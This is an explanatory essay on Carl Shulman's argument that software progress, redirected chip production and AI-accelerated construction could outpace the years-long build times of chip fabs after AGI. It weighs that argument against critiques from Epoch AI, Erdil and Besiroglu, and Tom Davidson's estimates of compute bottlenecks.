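# Carl Shulman's reply to the objection that chip factories would hold back rapid growth after AGI

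## The objection that chip factories take too long to build

Carl Shulman researches how advanced AI could change economic growth and national security. When he appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, he was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Shulman thinks that AI able to do AI research would speed up that research, and that faster growth in the wider economy would follow. An obvious objection is that AI runs on computer chips, and chip factories take years to build. If progress needs more chips, it seems to have to wait for the factories.

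The dispute is about the period around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. Some researchers expect AGI to bring an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each gain comes faster than the last. AI chips are the processors used to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Chip factories are called fabs.

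AI could improve AI through software progress, by finding algorithms and training methods that get the same performance from less computation. It could also design better chips or help produce more of them. Forecasters often combine these gains into "effective compute", which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. The time needed to build chip factories limits the amount of computation but not the efficiency of the software, which is why much of the argument is about software.

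### From a decision to a working fab

Nvidia designs AI chips but owns no fabs. It sends files of instructions to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading producer of advanced chips, which makes the chips on discs of silicon called wafers. TSMC depends on the Dutch firm ASML for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. No other company makes these machines in commercial volume, and ASML relies on specialised suppliers for the thousands of parts in each one. Each fab serves particular process nodes, which are generations of chip-making technology with labels such as 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm.

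After a chipmaker decides to expand, several steps delay the extra chips. It must first get permits and prepare the site. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, noted in 2025 that US federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, though it expected them to matter less in the current political climate. The chipmaker must then construct the building, including the clean room, the filtered hall that holds the machines.

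The machines have their own queue. Epoch AI put ASML's delivery time at 12 to 18 months. By 2026 customers were planning much further ahead: ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, described heavy ordering for 2028 and some interest in placing orders for 2029 and even 2030. (How many EUV tools ASML can make is a separate limit.)

A finished building produces nothing until engineers have installed and tuned the tools. TSMC's second fab in Arizona will have stood for well over a year before it produces chips in volume, even on its accelerated schedule. In April, on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that construction was complete and that volume production would begin in the second half of 2027. In October, TSMC was installing the equipment and had moved the start forward to the third quarter of 2027, according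 to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language report on a later call.

After that, output climbs slowly because a new fab starts with a low yield (the share of chips on each wafer that work), which engineers raise over many months. Wei said in April that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". Epoch AI estimates four to five years for a new leading-edge fab, including permits, which is at the upper end of Wei's three-to-five-year total.

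Other figures are lower, partly because they measure to an earlier point. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined roughly 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to production was 682 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*. That sample includes many older and simpler plants, and fabs start production well before they reach full yield. Build times also vary by location. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that builds high-tech plants, gave about 19 months for a recent large fab in Taiwan and about twice as long for one in the United States, as TrendForce (2025) reported.

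### The argument step by step

Put as premises and a conclusion, the objection runs:

1. Faster AI progress, or a much larger AI-run economy, requires more computation and therefore more AI chips.
2. Once existing fabs are running flat out, more chips require new fabs or re-equipped ones.
3. A new fab reaches full output three to five years after the decision to build it.
4. So for the length of one lead time (the delay between deciding to expand production and getting the extra output), past decisions largely fix the number of new chips.
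5. Therefore progress that depends on more chips cannot outrun fab construction.

TSMC's position in 2026 is good evidence for the fourth step. The company had money and eager customers but still could not meet demand. Wei expected supply to stay very tight through 2027 because fabs take two to three years to build. TSMC's capacity in 2026 depended on how much it had been willing to bet some years earlier, and such bets are uncomfortable. Early in 2026, Tom's Hardware quoted Wei as "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, since TSMC was about to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year.

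The rate of chip production is not completely fixed, though. TSMC was also converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm work, shifting capacity between nodes and getting more wafers out of its existing fabs. The lead time for new fabs prevents a sudden jump in the rate, but even at a fixed rate, existing fabs add chips to the world's total every month.

Because fabs take years to build, anyone who expects fast progress has to explain how it could happen without new ones. Suppose that the lead time is three years and that somebody claims AI capability will double every four months. Capability would double nine times, a 512-fold gain, before a fab begun on the first day could contribute, so all of that gain would have to come from something other than new fabs. With a five-year lead time, it would double fifteen times, a gain of about 33,000-fold.

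The four-month figure is close to Shulman's own. On the 2023 podcast he assumed that software progress doubled effective compute every eight months, and described the doubling time falling to four months as AI began to contribute as much to research as the human researchers did. These doublings come from software, so on his account step 5 does not apply to them. The first premise depends on a separate question, which is whether software can deliver these doublings without more chips.

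*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the general principle behind the objection. Its central parameter is the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. Growth can approach a vertical asymptote, becoming infinite in finite time in the model, only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. A loop that requires new chip factories takes years per trip, so it could produce that kind of growth only if each round of factories were built far faster than the one before. The paper also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches an asymptote, so ruling out an asymptote does not rule out very rapid growth.

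### Before AGI and after it

Shulman's two interviewers raised different problems. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked about progress toward AGI. He had estimated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, cost $50 million to $100 million to train, and he doubted that anyone could scale up by another four or five factors of ten without spending trillions of dollars. He said that fabs take "a decade or so to build" and asked whether existing fabs, plus those due in the next ten years, would be enough for a single training run with $100 billion of GPUs. If they were not, training runs could stop growing before anyone reached AGI, and there would be no intelligence explosion.

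By Wei's figures, Patel's estimate of a decade is two to three times too long. The correction helps Shulman's case somewhat, because a shortage that investors notice in one year can ease within the same decade. But it does not fully answer the objection, because the calculation of nine doublings above already uses the short end of Wei's range.

Rob Wiblin raised his version of the objection in June 2024, on 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He granted that AGI exists and gives excellent advice on building fabs, but asked whether fabs could multiply quickly even so. Building one today "takes many years", and some people suspect a physical limit that even a large supply of robots would not remove. In Shulman's picture, growth depends on how quickly machines can copy all the components of the machine economy, including chips, which might take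 only a few months. If fabs still took years to copy, the chip supply would hold back everything that runs on chips.

Evidence about present-day fabs applies more directly to Patel's version of the objection than to Wiblin's, because people will build the fabs that come before AGI, using roughly today's methods. For Wiblin's version, the evidence is only a starting point. Wei's "no shortcuts" describes what human engineers and today's suppliers can manage, but gives little indication of how much of the delay comes from physics and how much from scarce skill, cautious investment or waiting for permits. Shulman's answer to Wiblin mostly addresses the last three causes.

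### Sceptics of a fast feedback loop

Steve Newman's *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023) is an early general statement of scepticism, and fabs play only a small part in it. Newman, a software engineer, argued that improvements become harder to find as AI advances, so a self-improvement loop might level off. To illustrate how low returns could keep such a loop from accelerating, he described a manufacturer that spends $5 million on research to make a $10 million process 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than sixteen years to pay for itself.

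In the essay, Newman comes closest to the fab objection when he discusses what happens once AI can do all the work of AI research. He guessed that the effective number of researchers might then grow a hundredfold. The supply of GPUs would not keep pace, so the new researchers would have to wait for computing time to test their ideas. He concluded only that an explosion was uncertain. The essay is now mostly of historical interest, since its example of AI helping with research is GitHub Copilot, which at the time did little more than complete lines of code.

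Epoch AI's 2025 argument is more specific and quantitative, and it starts with investors. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, and it would cost at least a thousand times as much as today's hardware. Investors will therefore prefer to scale up perhaps tenfold at a time and see what the resulting products earn before paying for the next step. Epoch AI's example of an attempt to skip these steps is Sam Altman's effort in early 2024 to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, which investors and chipmakers greeted with disbelief.

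Each step also takes longer than the last, because slower parts of the supply chain limit larger purchases. Epoch AI estimated the delays as follows.

| What the step requires | Compute investment by one lab | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
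| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrading an existing fab | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Together, these figures imply that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. Investors therefore wait longer to learn about returns, and spending grows more slowly. Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which it estimated had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing by a factor of about 2.2 each year. Extrapolating that growth gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times push the date to about 2035. The delay is longer than the one-year rule seems to imply for an increase of less than a hundredfold because delays accumulate from one step to the next.

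The estimate applies to a lab's whole stock of compute. Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if labs gave them a larger share of that stock. After that, their growth would slow too. The slowdown in compute would also force researchers to run fewer or smaller experiments, which would make better algorithms harder to find. This is a problem for Shulman's reply because it suggests that a chip shortage could slow the software progress that is supposed to make up for the shortage.

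The direction of the effect seems much more certain than its size, so it is unclear how far to trust the 2035 date. In its main argument, the article uses a slope of about a year per tenfold increase, but in its closing caveats it uses eight months and says four months is also plausible. The investor half of the mechanism also has a rival explanation, since buyers of AI chips in 2026 were waiting for TSMC's capacity rather than holding back to study their returns.

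Epoch AI conceded that determined builders can beat the usual times. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the typical one to two years, and a government-backed crash programme might shorten other schedules. Epoch AI also said lead times could shrink further in a heavily automated world, with robots speeding up construction and AI improving the designs, but it called this very speculative and left it out of the forecast. The 2035 forecast therefore applies to a world in which people still do most of the work of building fabs.

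## Shulman's reply in 2023 and 2024

Shulman never set out his reply in one piece. Its parts are spread through Patel's 2023 interview (in hours and minutes, at about 0:16, 0:29–0:38, 1:29 and 1:34–1:40, with some supporting arithmetic at 1:53). In several of them, Shulman was answering questions about money or software rather than fabs. Put in order, the parts form this argument. Existing fabs could make many more AI chips than they do, and revenue from AI, if high enough, would pay for them. Better software would make all of those chips more productive at once. If the world still ran short of fabs, high chip prices and AI engineers would speed up construction.

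Part of the argument is much older. Shulman and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, gave a talk on it that Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). They compared two possibilities. If algorithms are the hard part of building AGI, hardware will keep improving while researchers search for them, and by the time someone succeeds there will be far more computing power than one AI needs. This surplus, which Sandberg called a "hardware overhang", would let the developer run many copies immediately. If hardware is the hard part, the first AGI will use nearly all the computing power its developer can afford, leaving little for extra copies, so the intelligence explosion can go only as fast as hardware grows.

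AI companies that spend as much as they can on each training run seem to be in the second situation, where the fab objection is strongest. But the 2010 summary did not distinguish between training an AI and running it. Training takes so much more computation than running one copy that the same chips can later run many copies. In 2023 Shulman estimated that the chips behind a training run costing hundreds of billions of dollars could run tens or hundreds of millions of human-scale minds. On that estimate, there is an overhang even when hardware is scarce.

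### Turning existing fabs over to AI

Shulman told Patel that fabs could supply a $100 billion training run. Nvidia's revenue was then $25 billion and TSMC's was over $50 billion. In 2021 Nvidia had provided about 7.5% of TSMC's revenue, mostly for gaming chips and other products unrelated to AI. Nvidia's AI chips therefore made up less than 4% of TSMC's business, and Shulman saw room for more than a tenfold increase if existing fabs switched to making them. Cloud companies could also use the AI chips they already owned for the largest training runs. He thought these changes would be enough for a $10 billion run, and that better chips, such as the H100, which Nvidia was then delivering, would raise the limit to $100 billion.

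A rough calculation with his figures supports him. Nvidia bought about $4 billion of TSMC's output and turned it into $25 billion of sales. At the same ratio, $100 billion of GPUs would need about $15 billion of TSMC's output, or 30% of the total. That is well below 100%, although the calculation mixes figures from different years and treats all of TSMC's capacity as interchangeable. In fact, a fab for an older process node cannot make the most advanced chips without new tools.

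Redirecting existing chip production to AI is also quick. Shulman estimated that the first chips of a new design would take a few months to arrive, compared with years for a new fab. But the capacity that can be redirected is limited, and by 2026 AI buyers were already queuing for TSMC's output.

### What a chip could earn

Patel also worried that nobody would pay for training runs thousands of times larger than GPT-4's. Shulman replied by asking whether each successive increase in spending would make sense. He was sure that companies would spend $1 billion on a run, since people at Google and Microsoft talked about a single percentage point of the search market as a billion-dollar matter. A $100 billion run would cost about as much as the largest technology companies' existing research budgets over several years. For the largest runs, he pointed to the wages paid for work that AGI could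 do, which make up $50 trillion to $70 trillion of the roughly $100 trillion the world economy produces each year.

Epoch AI later used a similar stepwise picture to predict a slowdown. Shulman and Epoch AI disagree about how long investors must wait for a return at each step. Shulman expected the wait to become very short as AI approached human ability, based on a simple calculation.

Skilled workers in rich countries often earn $100 an hour. Shulman said in 2023 that if a GPU costing tens of thousands of dollars could do the same work, it would pay for itself in a few weeks. He gave more specific figures to 80,000 Hours in 2024. An H100 cost about $30,000, so it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or 12.5 days of continuous work. In a year of 8,760 hours, it would earn $876,000, about 29 times its price.

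The calculation assumes that one H100, with good enough software, can replace one skilled person. Shulman thought the chip's raw speed was close to the human brain's, though it has less memory. To get around the memory limit, he suggested spreading one large model over, say, 1,000 GPUs, which would then run it at thousands of times the brain's frequency.

He also pointed out that chips would cost more if TSMC tried to expand very fast. In 2022 the company had about $70 billion of revenue and about $100 billion of plant and equipment, which it would normally use for many years. To recover that $100 billion in one year on top of its usual revenue, it would have to charge about 2.4 times as much. Even if the full price of a GPU rose by that factor, to about $73,000, the chip would earn it back in a month. In 2023 Shulman said that AI chips could earn enough to justify paying ten times as much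 for faster fab construction. If the chip itself cost ten times as much, it would take about four months to earn back its price.

One problem with relying on this sum is that the $100 wage reflects a world where skilled people are scarce, and tens of millions of AI workers would push it down. Shulman himself said in the 2024 interview that the price of a lawyer's or doctor's time would fall by a factor of tens of thousands or more relative to the price of a piece of toast. The sum is therefore much more accurate for the first chips to do such work than for the ten-millionth.

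The other problem, which matters more for fabs, is that a chip earning back its price in two weeks doesn't mean a fab can be built in two weeks. When Patel remarked that the calculation was about financial return, Shulman agreed that financial and physical returns would diverge. The calculation is a good response to Patel's doubt about money, but it does little to answer Wiblin's question about how fast anyone can build.

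### Better software on the same chips

Software is the most important part of the reply because improving it requires no construction. Shulman noted that Nvidia had more than 10,000 people designing chips, and that AI doing the work of a million designers could quickly find the remaining improvements that TSMC's existing process nodes allow. But a better design helps only the chips that TSMC makes afterwards, whereas developers can install better AI software on every GPU they already have.

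Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, which grew out of Shulman's earlier work, uses a measure called effective compute. Doubling software efficiency raises effective compute as much as doubling the number of chips.

The feedback loop works as follows. Better software lets the same chips do the work of more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, but Shulman thought that each doubling would need only 25% to 35% more effort than the one before, while the workforce would have doubled. If the first doubling takes eight months and each later one needs 30% more effort, the second takes 8 × 1.3 ÷ 2 = 5.2 months. Continuing in the same way gives:

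| Doubling | Effort needed | AI workforce | Months taken | Total months | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 2-fold |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2 | 5.2 | 13.2 | 4-fold |
| 3 | 1.7 | 4 | 3.4 | 16.6 | 8-fold |
| 4 | 2.2 | 8 | 2.2 | 18.8 | 16-fold |
| 5 | 2.9 | 16 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 32-fold |
| 6 | 3.7 | 32 | 0.9 | 21.1 | 64-fold |

A 64-fold gain in 21 months would arrive well before a new fab reached full output, which takes at least three years by C.C. Wei's figures. The time barely changes within Shulman's range, from 20 months at 25% to 22 months at 35%. The starting speed matters more. In 2024 he spoke of software doubling in about a year rather than eight months, and from that start the same gain takes 32 months, only slightly less than the fab's minimum of three years.

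The pace depends mostly on whether the effort needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the workforce. If each doubling needed twice the effort of the last, every doubling would take eight months and the 64-fold gain would take four years. If each needed more than twice the effort, progress would slow.

Shulman said the doublings would slow as software approached the best that the available hardware could support, so he did not expect the loop to fit infinitely many doublings into 23 months, as it would if taken literally. He thought that by the time they slowed, AI would be "wildly super intelligent", because it would combine human abilities with far more training and greater speed. It would also have begun to design better chips and new fab technology, though these would take longer to have an effect.

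The table assumes that AI does all the research from the first month, but Shulman's own account is more gradual. In it, the doubling time drops to four months once AI raises researchers' productivity by 50% to 100%. AI could reach that point while still weaker than people in many ways, because developers can run it cheaply in large numbers. For example, they can take a majority vote among many attempts at a problem, or have AI write huge numbers of programming exercises and then train on them.

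Full AGI would come much later in the process. Shulman estimated that fabs made tens of millions of advanced GPUs a year. If each GPU did the work of 40 of today's researchers and engineers, the workforce behind AI would grow from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions.

In 2023 Patel doubted that coding assistants amounted to such a loop. He has since changed his mind, and in November 2026 he explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* why he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. As part of his evidence, he cited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and had spent three months inside Anthropic. METR found that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably explained most of the acceleration. That is near the level of help at which Shulman expected the loop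 to start, at least for tasks with clear goals.

The table also assumes that chips do not separately limit research, which many economists doubt. By the sixth doubling, 32 times as many AI researchers would be sharing the same chips for their experiments. Shulman told Patel that some measured software progress depends on hardware, because developers with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms. When Patel asked about research ideas that need a $10 million trial run, Shulman accepted that experiments on very large models would be expensive. But he expected AI to learn more from small networks and from short mathematics and programming problems.

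### What Shulman conceded about fabs

Shulman did not think redirected fabs and better software could sustain progress indefinitely. He said training runs costing a trillion dollars or more would need new fabs. He expected a severe shortage to make the price of fabs "skyrocket" and lead to unprecedented efforts to expand production. AI could also do some of the skilled technical work for which companies like Nvidia struggle to hire thousands of top engineers.

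This works only if AI is already good enough to earn very high revenue and do advanced engineering. Otherwise, Shulman said, companies would reach $100 billion training runs without getting AGI. Software progress would slow, partly because the physicists and computer scientists willing to switch to AI would already have done so. Further progress would then depend on growth in the economy and the population. Patel suggested that resources would then grow by about 2% a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes more than a century.

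Shulman called moving chips, money and researchers into AI "a one-time thing". He thought this shift would probably be enough to start an intelligence explosion. Because it could happen only once, he considered advanced AI much more likely in the ten years after the interview than in a typical later decade. His reply to Patel therefore partly depends on AI becoming good enough before the extra resources run out.

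Patel also asked whether software alone could produce an explosion if hardware progress stopped. Shulman mostly explained instead how chips could get cheaper if chipmakers never developed another process node. A fab now earns most of its profit in the few years when its chips are the most advanced. If the technology stood still, a fab could make leading chips for much longer and spread development costs over many more of them. ASML's suppliers, who make exotic parts in tiny numbers, could switch to mass production. Shulman thought these savings might cut the cost of chips by another factor of ten, although electricity would cost as much as before.

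This does not avoid the wait for fabs, since the savings come from making 10 or 100 times as many chips. But it would make fabs a safer investment, because their owners would no longer have to worry about newer technology overtaking them.

### The 2024 answer on building fabs

Wiblin's question a year later was harder to answer with software, because it took AGI for granted. Shulman first noted that some companies that make technologically complex products have grown by 30% or 50% a year for many years. Output doubles in about 2.6 years at 30% and 1.7 years at 50%. These precedents show that complex industries can grow quickly without AGI, but Shulman expects the whole machine economy to double in a few months, so he needed further arguments to explain the difference.

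Shulman argued that TSMC and ASML expand much more slowly than they could because they fear being left with idle plants. In 2023 TSMC said AI chips made up 6% of its revenue and expected the share to reach only the teens within five years, a forecast Shulman thought too low. He said chipmakers would have little reason to worry about demand if AGI were producing enormous returns. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, was nervous even in the middle of the 2026 shortage, which suggests that this caution does cause some of the delay.

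Shulman also said that chipmakers have to find, move and train specialists, and may have to dismiss them a few years later if demand falls. He argued that AGI would supply as much engineering skill as anyone wanted, and that people without specialist training could do the physical work under its direction until there were enough robots. He also expected AI to find improvements throughout the supply chain and keep every part of it running around the clock. Engineers would choose designs that were quick to build, even if they were less efficient over ten years.

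Shulman argued that competition between governments would lead at least one of them to grant the permits. A country that allowed rapid construction could become much richer than its neighbours, so some government would choose to allow it. He cited the United Arab Emirates' development of Dubai as a precedent.

These arguments address human causes of delay, but Shulman recognised that some steps, such as growing a crystal or letting metal cool, might take a fixed amount of time however many workers were available. He had looked for a step like this that would prevent fast growth and had not found a good candidate. Chip production is a possible one, because he estimated that a new design takes a few months to produce, and a fab that makes chips for its own successors cannot copy itself faster than it can make a chip. A delay of a few months would still allow growth much faster than today's.

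Shulman was less sure about software in 2024 than the 2023 interview might suggest. He told Wiblin that software feedback alone might raise AI's abilities by several factors of ten, but that the process might need more hardware along the way. He called the initial strength of the software loop "one source of uncertainty". He was still relatively confident of a period of rapid growth, because AI could also improve chip technology and help build more fabs. If the software loop is weak, that confidence depends on how fast fabs can expand.

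## Whether software can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips

Shulman's software loop assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the speed of research. Many economists doubt this, because AI research needs experiments as well as researchers. Testing an idea for a better training method usually requires training one model with it and another without it. That uses research compute, the computation developers spend on experiments. With a fixed stock of chips and a thousand times as many researchers, each would have a thousandth as much research compute as before.

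### How fixed chips could limit research speed

Economists often describe a problem like this with a "constant elasticity of substitution" formula, which combines two inputs into one output:

R = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is the speed of software research, L is research labour (human or AI), and C is research compute. All three equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters compared with compute. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ).

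When ρ is below zero, the elasticity is below 1 and the scarcer input limits output. If C stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and R approaches a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/ρ). With a = 0.5, the ceiling is 32 times today's speed if ρ = −0.2, but only twice if ρ = −1. There is no ceiling if ρ is zero or above.

To see what this means for software, take 8 months for the first doubling at today's pace and 30% more effort for each later one, as in Shulman's example. Ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, would take 341 months at today's pace. Dividing by the ceiling gives the time they would take with unlimited AI labour:

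| ρ | Elasticity | Maximum research speed | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times today's | 14 years |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times | 11 months |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times | 10 days |

The ten-day figure is unrealistic because a single large training run can take months. But the table shows why the dispute depends on ρ, which nobody has measured well. In every row, research jumps to its maximum speed, and then each doubling takes 30% longer than the last. If the maximum speed is high, software can still improve a lot before this slowdown matters. A new fab takes at least three years, and in that time software would double about 14 times if ρ = −0.2 and five times if ρ = −1.

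Unlimited labour is an extreme assumption. If the workforce starts at today's size and doubles only when software does, a 64-fold gain takes 43 months at ρ = −0.2 and 62 months at ρ = −1, both more than three years, compared with 21 months in Shulman's version. His reply is therefore much stronger if AGI brings a sudden jump in research labour. He expected a roughly ten-thousandfold increase, which at ρ = −0.2 would make research about 15 times faster even before the loop added more workers.

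### Two opposite estimates from AI companies

Epoch AI based its estimate on work by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7, or ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI thought that a value like this would stop a software loop before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They used 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a firm that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher, and the shift will be larger if the two are easy to substitute. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared each firm's ratio of research compute to staff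 with its ratio of wages to compute prices. The elasticity is the slope of that relationship in logarithms.

They got opposite answers depending on how they defined the second input. With raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which implies no ceiling on what unlimited AI labour could achieve. When they instead used the number of near-frontier experiments a firm could run, calculated by dividing research compute by the compute used for training models, the elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With an elasticity of zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

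The difference comes from how prices changed. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and firms shifted spending towards it, as one would expect if compute were replacing labour. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Firms still spent a larger share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that they could not easily do without them.

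Whitfill and Wu urged caution about both results. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they applied OpenAI's reported 2024 ratio, one unit of research compute for every three of training compute, to every firm in every year. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, which is a serious weakness in a study of how firms respond when experiments are scarce. They also had to estimate many wages and treated all researchers as equally able.

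The raw-compute estimate of 2.58 is also less secure than it appears. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They called the results qualitatively similar, but the estimate moved from above 1 to below it, and 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12. The study identifies a very important question, whether useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, but has too little data to answer it.

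### Erdil and Besiroglu's case against an intelligence explosion

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think that hardware is essential to software progress. They worked at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. When Patel interviewed them in April 2025, they expected explosive economic growth but did not find an intelligence explosion plausible. Besiroglu said the term was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", which would single out one of many changes that had to happen together.

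Besiroglu's main evidence was that software and hardware tend to improve at similar rates. Traditional software had become about 30% more efficient each year, which he said roughly matched the long-run improvement in chips. Progress in AI algorithms sped up in the deep learning era, just as developers began using much more compute. New methods also came mostly from labs with many GPUs, and several of the most important made better use of hardware, including the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He added that even if experiments did not matter for progress, estimates of the returns to research effort left it unclear whether it would accelerate.

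Patel objected that this was only a correlation, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far less compute. Erdil replied that when two inputs are complements, either can be the bottleneck, so a lab with poor priorities can waste many chips. Patel also mentioned a survey in which AI researchers guessed that with a thirtieth of their compute they would still make a third as much progress. If the formula gives both inputs equal weight, that guess implies a ρ above zero. Erdil thought the researchers were guessing about the wrong situation, because a researcher with few chips still benefits from discoveries made by others who have many. Nobody has seen what happens when the whole industry has a thirtieth of its compute.

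That reply weakens the survey evidence, but it also makes Erdil and Besiroglu's own position hard to test. Besiroglu said that the data were "really quite poor", since companies rarely expand one input enormously while holding the other fixed. He also conceded that if AGI arrived in 2027, he would think a software-only explosion quite likely, because compute would not have grown very much by then and most of the progress must have come from software.

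### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson, now at the research group Forethought, considers compute bottlenecks the best objection to a software-driven explosion. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he gave several reasons to think the economists' estimates are too pessimistic. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but a software loop would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey he cited guessed that progress would be six times faster if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best rather than its median researcher.

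Davidson also argued that estimates over longer periods tend to show easier substitution between inputs, perhaps because firms find new ways to work when one input becomes plentiful. Human organisations need years to do this, but he thought fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. They would need only one route to better AI that did not depend heavily on compute, such as learning from small experiments or building better tools around existing models.

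Economic estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings of about 2 to 100 times today's speed. Davidson found a ceiling below 10 implausible because, with unlimited brilliant researchers, a lab could improve every layer of its code, design much better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. A washing machine factory has far less room for such improvements. He judged, partly from conversations with AI researchers, that ρ was most likely between −0.2 and 0, but accepted that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling.

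He goes further in his reply about experiments and questions whether C is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of AI capability on the same chips. Labour and experiments then grow together, and because doubling both inputs doubles R in the formula, the ceiling disappears. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that these don't take less compute as algorithms improve, because the frontier keeps moving. Davidson responded that the number of such experiments the world could run had fallen over the previous ten years, as training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithms had kept improving.

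Another historical argument came from a commenter on Davidson's note, who said that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, but labour by only three or four. If each were a poor substitute for the other, researchers should have become the bottleneck and labs should have been spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, but they were still spending heavily on them. Davidson accepted this as a strong objection to the simple formula, and it moved him further towards a value of ρ above −0.2. He thought it was a weaker objection to the version with near-frontier experiments, because the number of those experiments had not grown in the same way.

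Overall, Forethought gave a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which Davidson defined as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. Under the assumptions behind the table above, such a gain would take more than five years at ρ = −0.2 and about two months at ρ = −0.1. Software could fall well short of this demanding threshold and still sustain progress during the years it takes to build new fabs.

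### Evidence from 2026

By late 2026, AI was doing enough research for people to measure its effects. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI designs experiments and interprets the results. A model or a human expert proposed experiments on eight AI research problems, and the same coding agent ran them on one H100 GPU. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing time than the best human attempt to reach the same score, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This efficiency advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

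In the formula, better experimental judgement works like an increase in C, so this supports Davidson's claim that AI can get more out of the same chips. But the tasks gave quick feedback and were easy to check, and each experiment had to fit on one GPU, so the results do not show whether small experiments can replace near-frontier ones. Although AI was reaching expert-level results much sooner, Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration in the quality of the final solutions. Measured against the experts and ignoring the compute used, scores had doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

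Evidence from inside the companies bears more directly on the question but is harder to interpret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The models' log-perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict text they have not seen, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

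These figures do not separate better algorithms from larger training runs. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, part of the improvement came from extra chips, and research done by AI may have contributed little. Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems.

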